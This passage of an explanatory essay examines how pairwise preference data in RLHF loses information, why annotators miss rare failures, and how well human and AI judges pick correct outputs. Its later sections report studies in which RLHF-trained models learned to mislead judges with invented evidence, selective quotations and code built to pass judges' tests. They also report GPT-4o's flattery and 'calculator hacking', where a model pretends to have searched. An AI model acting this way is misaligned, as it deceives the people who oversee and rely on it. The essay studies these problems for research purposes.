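Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, used an analogy to voting to work out how much value can be lost because the margins are missing. They assume that a language model already has a stock of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which query. Queries are the voters, strategies are the candidates, and each query's ballot ranks the strategies by how well they answer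 it. Because the model can't tell every query apart, it must often use one strategy for a whole group, much as an electoral district has a single representative.

Numbers that fit one of their examples show what can go wrong:

| Strategy | Value on query 1 | Value on query 2 | Value on query 3 | Total value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 67% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 33% |
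| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 50% |

Strategy C is never the best, but it is always close and gives the most value overall. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains why RLHF chooses Strategy A instead. With unlimited comparisons, and freedom to give each option any score, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. This holds even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In that case, according to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), training finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the choices.

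Zhao and colleagues then proved that the problem extends beyond RLHF to any algorithm that learns only from comparisons. They measured the loss by distortion, which is the value of the best model that training could have produced divided by the value of the model it did produce. For any such algorithm and any starting model, some set of values makes the distortion at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 therefore multiplies the bound by ten. The bound holds even when the judge sees everything, never errs and answers as many questions as the algorithm asks.

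This is a worst-case result. The theorem guarantees that some bad set of values exists, but not that anyone's real values resemble it. It also requires far more possible queries than strategies, so that the model can't keep a separate strategy for each query.

Whether noise in people's choices reveals how strongly they prefer an option depends on how the noise works. Zhao and colleagues concede that the usual exponential form of the Bradley-Terry model can reveal strength of preference. In that form, people choose the better option 73% of the time when the values differ by one point, and over 99.99% of the time when they differ by ten. They therefore analysed another version, in which the chance of choosing an option is its value divided by the sum of the two values. Under this rule, people choose an option with a value of 2 over one with a value of 1 in 67% of comparisons, and they choose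 20 over 10 exactly as often. The choices can't show that one query matters ten times as much as another, and the worst-case distortion grows in proportion to the number of strategies. Zhao and colleagues object to relying on the exponential form because a developer would have to know in advance which formula people follow.

They suggest backtracking as a realistic case. A model backtracks when it rechecks or revises its own reasoning. They found two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. That preference is sensible when both answers are correct, but backtracking is most useful when the direct route leads to a wrong answer, and the experiment excluded such pairs by design. Because the annotator was a language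 model, the result is only indirect evidence about people.

### When users want different things

The favourable result also assumed that all users have the same values. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that every user chooses by the usual Bradley-Terry formula but allows their values to differ.

In one hypothetical population, 80% of users value answer A one point above answer B, while the other 20% value B ten points above A. The majority picks A 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins about 58% of comparisons, even though it is worth 1.2 points less than B on average. In a second population, everyone values A 0.34 points above B. A again wins about 58% of comparisons, but here it is the better answer. If each user supplies only one comparison, the data cannot distinguish these populations, however many users there are. As Halpern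 and colleagues explain, the formula that converts preference strength into a win rate is curved. A five-point preference already produces a win rate above 99%, so a ten-point preference can barely raise it further.

Gölz and colleagues calculated how much value users can lose this way. They set all values between 0 and 1 and used β to describe how sharply choices follow values. At β = 5, for example, users choose correctly 99% of the time when the gap in value between two options is as large as possible. With one comparison per user, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2, so at β = 5 the average user might get only 40% of the available value.

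Nash learning, an alternative to standard RLHF, trains a model so that its answers win at least half the time against those of any rival. For large β, its worst case is roughly β/2, even with the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. The worst case for standard RLHF is at least twice as bad, and the penalty can make it grow exponentially with β. A better algorithm can therefore reduce the loss, but it can't recover the information that single comparisons leave out.

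One remedy is to ask each person more than once. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, studied repeated comparisons of the same two models by the same user on the same task. The repeats give each user's win rate, from which a developer can estimate how strongly that user prefers one model. The simplest method averages these estimates, but it needs about four times as many repeats when the gap between the models is half as large. Better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats each time the gap halves, and Aiyer and Shao proved that no method can improve on this rate.

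Their proof treats each repeat as an independent choice, but a real person who sees the same pair again may remember her answer. Repeats are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao cite data from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots, in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Asking each person slightly different questions may be more practical. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three answers, can reveal the mixture of preferences in a population, under extra assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

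### Recording how much better

A developer can also ask annotators for the margin. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem from voting theory that adding a modest amount of cardinal feedback to the comparisons stops distortion from growing with the number of strategies. The number of cardinal questions needed grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from 100 strategies to 10,000 only quadruples it. The cardinal feedback could be flags on especially poor answers or ratings of preference strength. A simpler workaround is to tell annotators to call a tie unless one answer is significantly better, but this suits only tasks where success is coarse, such as pass or fail.

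Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The annotators reported that this took 6–10% longer than comparison alone. In theory, enough accurate amounts always identify the best model. In a small-scale test, annotators also said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on winners alone. However, no money changed hands, and the prices people state can contradict their choices, as when Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often put a higher price on the bet they had rejected.

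Response time may give the same kind of information without extra work from annotators, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *ResponseRank* (2025) both use it to train reward models. With written answers, though, a choice may be slow only because there was a lot to read.

None of these signals can contain more than the judge knows. The judge who values a clean log at 3.6 points and a visible error at −1 would, if asked, rate the clean log 4.6 points better. Training on that figure would reward the assistant for hiding errors, and because the figure is large, this comparison would get more weight than most others in the data.

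## Failures too rare to appear in the compared answers

The proofs about unlimited comparisons assume that the judge will eventually see everything a system can do. Real datasets are finite, and some failures are so rare that almost no annotators see one. This problem differs from a flaw that annotators can't detect even though it appears in every answer, and from the flattery of the 2025 GPT-4o update, which was common enough for ordinary users to encounter.

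If a chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers, a developer who collects 50,000 pairs will have about ten dangerous answers among 100,000. Two of them will almost never land in the same pair, so only about ten comparisons, or 0.02% of the data, carry any information about the problem. If annotators choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they will pick the worse answer by accident in about 2,500 pairs, far more than the ten that contain a dangerous dose. The reward model must also be trained to detect what the ten rejected answers have in common, which is hard if one doubles a child's paracetamol and another confuses milligrams with micrograms.

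If the failure occurs once in a million answers, there is a 90% chance that the 50,000 pairs contain no example of it.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a reviewer reads n answers and finds no failure. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If each answer fails with probability p, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the limit:

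(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

A sample of 100,000 answers with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of one in 33,000. Any higher rate would produce such a sample less than one time in twenty. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, that rate would mean about 30,000 daily failures.

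In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses the same reasoning to work out when someone can stop checking an AI model's drafts. In his example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to fix if it is missed. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and a reviewer would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error to establish that. The limit must be much stricter when the error could be a dangerous dose. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a reviewer would need three million clean answers, which is 25 years of full-time work at a minute per answer.

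The rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure and that the tested answers resemble the ones users will get. If she notices only half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

### How the more harmful model can win

Suppose that model A's ordinary answers are 0.5 units better than model B's, but one in 10,000 of A's answers causes harm worth 10,000 units. Spread over all its answers, the harm costs 1 unit per answer, so A's average advantage over B is

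0.5 − 10,000/10,000 = −0.5

A judge who always picks the better answer still prefers A in 9,999 of 10,000 comparisons. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks A about 62% of the time, and the harmful answers lower that figure by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

The comparison format is part of the problem, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of the critical medical error. Scores could do better in principle, though a scale from one to ten cannot represent a harm of 10,000 units. Even an unlimited scale helps only if the failure appears in the sample. A sample of 10,000 answers from model A has a 37% chance of containing no harmful answer, in which case A's average score would be half a unit higher than the other model's.

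### Why people overlook rare targets

The ten dangerous answers are useful only if annotators notice them. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the low-prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, a person looks at one image at a time and says whether it contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

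Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may give up searching sooner, or they may need stronger evidence before they report something unusual. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that in some circumstances people get into the habit of answering "absent" and press the button too quickly. Based on an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

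Professionals also miss rare problems. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 test cases to the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months. Half of the test cases showed cancer, but the researchers added them so slowly that only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test cases. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible to readers who expected to find cancer.

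The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so prevalence wasn't the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

People miss targets even more often when the targets appear less than 1% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* draws on millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers is 15 times rarer than that 0.15% threshold.

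### Which remedies worked

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before answering didn't remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets. Experiments with two searchers gave conflicting results.

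Planting extra targets works better. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained one. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either in a batch or scattered among the others. Either way, students found more of the remaining targets without more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier test by Wolfe's group also improved detection, but with more false alarms. In breast screening, planted cases were no better than having two people read each scan, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

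The benefit is also narrow. Students who searched for both T and O got no better at finding one letter when all the planted targets were the other. If the same holds for text, planting dangerous doses in the answers an annotator compares would help her notice them but would not help her notice invented court cases.

One remedy removed the effect completely, and it resembles a pairwise comparison. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and others in which people picked the item that looked most like a target instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect came back in a later study, where people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. Asking annotators which of two answers is more likely to hurt someone might therefore catch more failures than asking them to flag dangerous answers. But annotators are usually asked which answer is better,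 which doesn't direct their attention to danger.

### Tests on people who label data, and on AI reviewers

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence about data for AI. Students labelled single images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote among seven students did even worse, since voting doesn't remove an error that most judges share.

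Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled throughout. Labellers missed fewer of them when half of the images used for feedback showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

Lijo tested AI reviewers instead of people, having them check short company briefs that another model had drafted, each with nine figures. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs passed review with a wrong figure. The reviewer was responding to the error rate it was given, whereas people in the visual experiments respond at least partly to how often they encounter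 targets.

All of these experiments used single items, and no published study seems to have measured the effect in people comparing chatbot answers. The effect could be weaker in text, where a dangerous sentence may stand out to anyone who reads it, or stronger, because annotators usually aren't looking for anything in particular. If annotators missed 30% of the dangerous doses, as the radiologists did with cancers, seven of the ten informative comparisons would remain.

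### Provoking and forecasting rare failures

Developers search for prompts that provoke a failure instead of waiting for it to turn up. This can quickly prove that the failure is possible, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one example doesn't show how likely the failure is.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares failure rates in real use with failure rates on tests built from prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In the category "violent wrongdoing", GPT-5.1 failed 4.1% of these tests and its predecessor GPT-5 failed 1.8%, which suggests that the newer model was worse. But in real use, the failure rate fell from 35.2 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5 to 19.7 with GPT-5.1. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor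 of at least 1.5, the tests predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time.

Jones and colleagues try to extrapolate from a small test. They give a model the same query many times and record how often the unwanted behaviour appears, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe in a single trial but has an elicitation probability of 0.1%. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

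Some invented numbers show how the forecast works. Say that the most dangerous query has an elicitation probability of about 0.1% in a set of 100 and 1% in a set of 1,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so a tenfold increase in queries brought the logarithm a third of the way to zero. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase does the same:

| Number of queries | Logarithm | Highest elicitation probability |
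|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −2.0 | 13% |

The researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They tested the method on versions of Claude, using 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less work than generating and judging whole answers.

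A forecast that can be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is more informative than a clean sample alone. Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, and they assumed that the queries in use would be of the same kind as those in the test. A developer must also specify the behaviour in advance, so the method can't forecast a failure that nobody has thought of.

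### Failure rates in real conversations

Companies with many users can count rare events directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that, among users active in a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat.

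OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% show signs of psychosis or mania. If 50,000 messages were sampled at random and each was used for one pair of answers, about 25 pairs would respond to a message of the first kind and about five to a message of the second. Bad answers could be rarer still, because the chatbot might answer most of these messages well.

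Such events are also hard to count. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is dangerous and that an automated detector correctly classifies 99% of dangerous messages and 99% of harmless ones. In a million messages, it flags 99 of the 100 dangerous ones but also 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged messages are dangerous.

Williams and colleagues have since measured failures themselves, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They also tried to forecast the failure rates of new models. Their method, deployment simulation, takes real conversations with an older model, has the new model write the next answer, and uses an automated grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final forecasts after its release but before looking at the results. Some of the rates per 100,000 answers were:

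| Type of failure | Forecast | Measured in use |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 |

A comparison dataset of 50,000 pairs contains 100,000 answers, so the right-hand column also gives the number of failures to expect in a dataset of that size with similar answers. About four would involve self-harm.

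In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real conditions closely enough. Most forecasts were within a factor of five, and the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories, however, it did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the model before it. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed.

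### Training on failures collected on purpose

Once a developer has found a rare failure, comparisons can help train it away. The developer collects prompts that provoke the failure, generates several answers to each, and asks annotators to choose the safe ones. Replacing 1,000 of the 50,000 pairs with such examples raises the number of informative comparisons from about ten to about 1,000. Because the annotators now expect the failure, they should also be less likely to overlook it.

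OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations shows that collecting hard cases can help reduce failures. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. The company estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Even these specialists agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say which training signal produced the improvement, so the result supports collecting rare cases but not using comparisons in particular.

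Such an improvement would hardly show up in ordinary comparisons. In 2026, OpenAI tested "safety summaries", part of an effort to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. A developer who relied only on everyday preferences would have had no reason to add them.

Collected examples cover only failures already found. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million; the chance is about 10%. They suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the skewed sample. Even this could miss failures that arise from a new ability, such as using a tool that earlier models didn't have, because old conversations may never call for it.

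Checking that the training worked takes far more answers than the training did. A developer needs about 300,000 new answers with no failures to show with 95% confidence that a failure's rate has fallen from one in 10,000 answers to below one in 100,000. The developer also has to repeat the check on the next model, since rates can rise again between versions. For example, extremism failures rose from 0.8 per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.2 to 4.6 in GPT-5.4.

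## Experiments in which the correct choice was known

The breast-screening researchers could count missed cancers because they knew which of the added scans showed cancer. Pairwise comparison can be tested the same way. Researchers give people two outputs, one of which is better according to a ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the judgement being tested. They then count how often people pick the better one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

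### Choosing between two programs

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, ran such a test on computer code. They assembled 1,219 pairs of programs in which one was better in a way that software could check:

- In 660 pairs, one program was a correct solution written by a person, and the other was a language model's solution that had failed a test.
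- In 352 pairs, both programs worked, but one needed fewer processor instructions.
- In 207 pairs, an automated scanner had found a security flaw in one program. GPT-4o had written the other as a repaired version, and the scanner no longer raised the warning.

Eighteen software developers judged the pairs, with three votes on each. Two thirds had computer science degrees, and nearly all had more than two years' programming experience. They spent 7.8 minutes per pair on average, while the people who compared OpenAI's video clips spent three to five seconds.

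The majority scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. Liu and colleagues gave half a mark whenever the developers did not settle on a winner, so the scores can be broken down further:

| Property | Right choice | No winner | Wrong choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

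The developers rarely picked the vulnerable program, although their security score looks close to guesswork. They called most pairs equally secure, and when they did choose, they were right 87% of the time. They made far more wrong choices about efficiency, where the majority was right in 78% of the pairs it decided. If the three made their errors independently, a single developer would be right about 70% of the time, and training data often contains only one developer's vote.

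The developers' confidence gave little warning of these errors. Nobody reported low confidence in any category. They reported "very high" confidence in 32% of correctness judgements, 19% of security judgements and 11% of efficiency judgements, so they were very sure about security more often than about efficiency, even though they scored better on efficiency. Their notes suggest that correctness was easier partly because a developer can run a program to see whether it works. A security flaw usually stays invisible until someone attacks the program.

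This error came from the developers' judgment, since the repaired and vulnerable programs were side by side and the difference was visible. Scoring each program out of ten would not have helped, because a developer who thinks two programs are equally secure would give them the same score. Allowing ties did help. Developers forced to choose might have picked the neater program, and a reward model would then have learned to favor neatness instead of security.

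Some of the ties may have been correct, because security scanners make mistakes. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) checked two widely used scanners against programs whose flaws were known. Only 65% of one scanner's reports and 61% of the other's matched the true labels. These may not be the scanners used for the 207 pairs, but it would be unwise to treat every tie as a missed flaw.

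Liu and colleagues also gave the pairs to language models. Mistral Large 2 had the highest security score, 99.5%, and also beat the developers on efficiency, with 81.2%. On correctness, the best model scored 68.9%, well below the developers. The models date from 2024, so their weakness at spotting correct code is now mainly of historical interest. Their security scores may overstate their ability, since another language model had written every repaired program. A human judgement cost about $6.10 per pair at California's minimum wage, roughly a hundred times as much as one from the largest model.

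The researchers trained judge models on code with the explanatory comments removed. When they put the comments back, the models' accuracy at judging correctness fell by 6% to 10%, perhaps because a reassuring comment makes faulty code look better. Annotators who compare chatbots' programs normally see the comments.

Developers also overlook security flaws when they see one program at a time. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which developers wrote code with an AI assistant. In just two of them, the developer caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out. One developer noticed that the profile-editing code accepted whatever identity the request contained, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns. In the remaining twelve sessions, developers either didn't review the code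 for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

This doesn't mean that people do worse with AI help than without it. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) are testing whether AI-assisted repairs are more likely than handmade ones to leave a program working normally but still vulnerable. In their pilot, eight doctoral students repaired programs by hand and with GPT-4o-mini, and hidden tests checked the results. Two of the 16 handmade repairs had this defect, and none of the 16 assisted ones did. The sample is too small to settle the question, but the difference is in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

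### Planted factual errors and research plans

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) created their own ground truth for factual accuracy. They had GPT-4o-mini write two short answers to each of 100 questions, then changed one to three facts in one of the answers, such as a name, number or date, without changing its style. They corrected any obvious errors in the other answer.

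Three non-expert annotators compared the texts. On average, they called 18% of the pairs a tie and preferred the more accurate text in 77% of the rest. This means they chose the more accurate text in about 63% of all pairs and the less accurate one in about 19%. Because they were giving preferences, some may have chosen the text they thought better written.

Viewing the texts side by side could have exposed some of the errors. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, for example, one text gives the tower eight storeys and the other nine. But each text contains a dozen or more facts, so a conflict like this is easy to miss.

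On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose the accurate text 63% of the time when asked simply to pick the better one. Its accuracy rose to 81% with a tool that split each text into separate claims and checked them by web search. Longer instructions, which told the model to write its own answer first, raised accuracy to 78% without any search, and adding the tool then raised it by only two more points. The model compared two texts in every case, so the improvement came from how it judged them.

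Two experiments from 2026 give similar figures for people, though their measures of correctness are less reliable. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, eight annotators with access to the relevant background material compared conversations in which an AI system had answered a question. They called 39 of 96 pairs equal. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score. A language model had assigned those scores, so the result measures people's agreement with a model rather than with an independent standard of correctness.

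*SciΠvot* (2026) tested experts on a harder choice, between two plans for continuing a research project that was new to them. The thirteen doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers could use an AI agent to help, and they picked the right plan in 73.4% of 248 cases. The benchmark measures whether a judge can recognise a correction that a human researcher made, so the "right" plan is the one an expert favoured at the time, and the other might have worked just as well.

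Choosing the accurate text 77% of the time may be good enough for training if the remaining errors are random. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that win rate puts the accurate text 1.2 points ahead, so the reward model would learn to favour accuracy. But if the errors mostly favour well-written false answers, a language model trained on the reward model's scores can score higher by making its false answers better written.

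### Training a model against fallible judges

These tests used fixed programs and texts, but a model in RLHF changes in response to its judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's output before and after such training.

The experiments used two tasks. In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, and it had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a solution in Python, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a set that averaged 34. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters each.

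Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's verdicts on single arguments, and the other learned from pairwise votes on Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot, people had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude reward matched individual human judgements almost as closely as those judgements matched one another.

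The people who then evaluated the models saw one output at a time, not two. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which takes around a quarter of an hour to read. Ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Correct verdicts earned more money. The results were:

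| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on single arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, pairwise votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that judges accept as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. The models' true accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

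The judges took as much care after the model's training as before. Those judging the reading task used their full three minutes both times, and those judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the training. Most judges got worse, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible ones. A model trained on the ground truth instead became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

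### How wrong answers became convincing

Before training, the reading model's faults were easy to spot. It would begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or invent evidence unrelated to the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was relevant. To support a wrong answer about open-access journals, it produced what looked like quotations from economic studies, with figures in the billions, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could fool even a judge who checked them.

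After training, the model's programs changed in ways that made the judges' shortcuts less effective. Many judges looked first for familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of them. Its faulty programs also had fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic, so judges resorted to a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests but every test the judge wrote, while the earlier model's program passed 58% but failed the judge's first test.

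People can reward the same qualities without any such training. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators scored chatbot answers over three rounds. They tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their training as a standard form of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the code. During training, the software had cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. When they checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, it rated 86% to 89% of them as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the passage, so they could not tell a true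 quotation from an invented one.

A model in that position can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues found that the trained models' answers barely depended on the question. In their reruns, the models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. On the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

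They then repaired the version that used pairwise votes. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer model that could handle it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they hid the passages again but kept the newer model and the new instructions, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline had depended partly on the older model or its instructions.

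The forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because real judges don't have time to check a long article and a reward model that isn't given the article imitates them. They added that many companies outside the largest laboratories also have to shorten their inputs. They maintained that the deception was unintended, since they had neither asked for it nor rewarded it directly, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues answered that Wen's paper had never mentioned these design choices.

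The critics have the stronger argument about what is standard, since a developer who discovered that the reward model had no access to the source text would fix it. But the critics repaired only one of the three training runs and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They showed that the model had learned to answer correctly, but didn't measure whether its remaining errors still fooled people. The repair also doesn't change the finding that Wen's judges, who had the whole passage, accepted many more wrong answers after training than before. The experiment is best read as showing what happens when the source of the reward lacks access to the relevant facts, as in the theory of hidden information, and not as an estimate of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

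*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used self-contained questions in mathematics and general knowledge, so its evidence doesn't depend on hidden passages. The study followed Tulu 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, through its training and tested whether its explanations helped raters catch its mistakes. It looked in particular at how often an explanation led raters to reject a wrong answer they had accepted when they saw only the answer. On school mathematics problems, this rate fell from 72% before direct preference optimization to 60% afterwards.

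The raters in that comparison were three small language models. Zhu and colleagues had checked such raters against 19 undergraduates and found moderate agreement. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one, so explanations gave them no clear help. Part of the fall from 72% to 60% may also have occurred simply because the remaining mistakes were on harder problems. As a model improves, it solves the easier problems, and mistakes on the harder ones are more difficult for anyone to spot. Wen's comparison of the same questions before and after training avoids this problem.

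### Whether the judge or the format was at fault

None of these experiments had the same people judge the same outputs both in pairs and one at a time, which would isolate the effect of the format. Several still provide partial evidence about that effect.

Wen's two reading rewards come closest to a comparison of single verdicts with pairwise votes. Training on verdicts about single arguments raised the false positive rate by 24.1 points, and training on pairwise votes raised it by 23.5. The two sets of judgements also differed in other ways, including who gave them and what they were about, so the similar results could be a coincidence. Still, they give no reason to think that replacing comparisons with single verdicts would have protected the judges. Both runs used a reward model that had no access to the passage.

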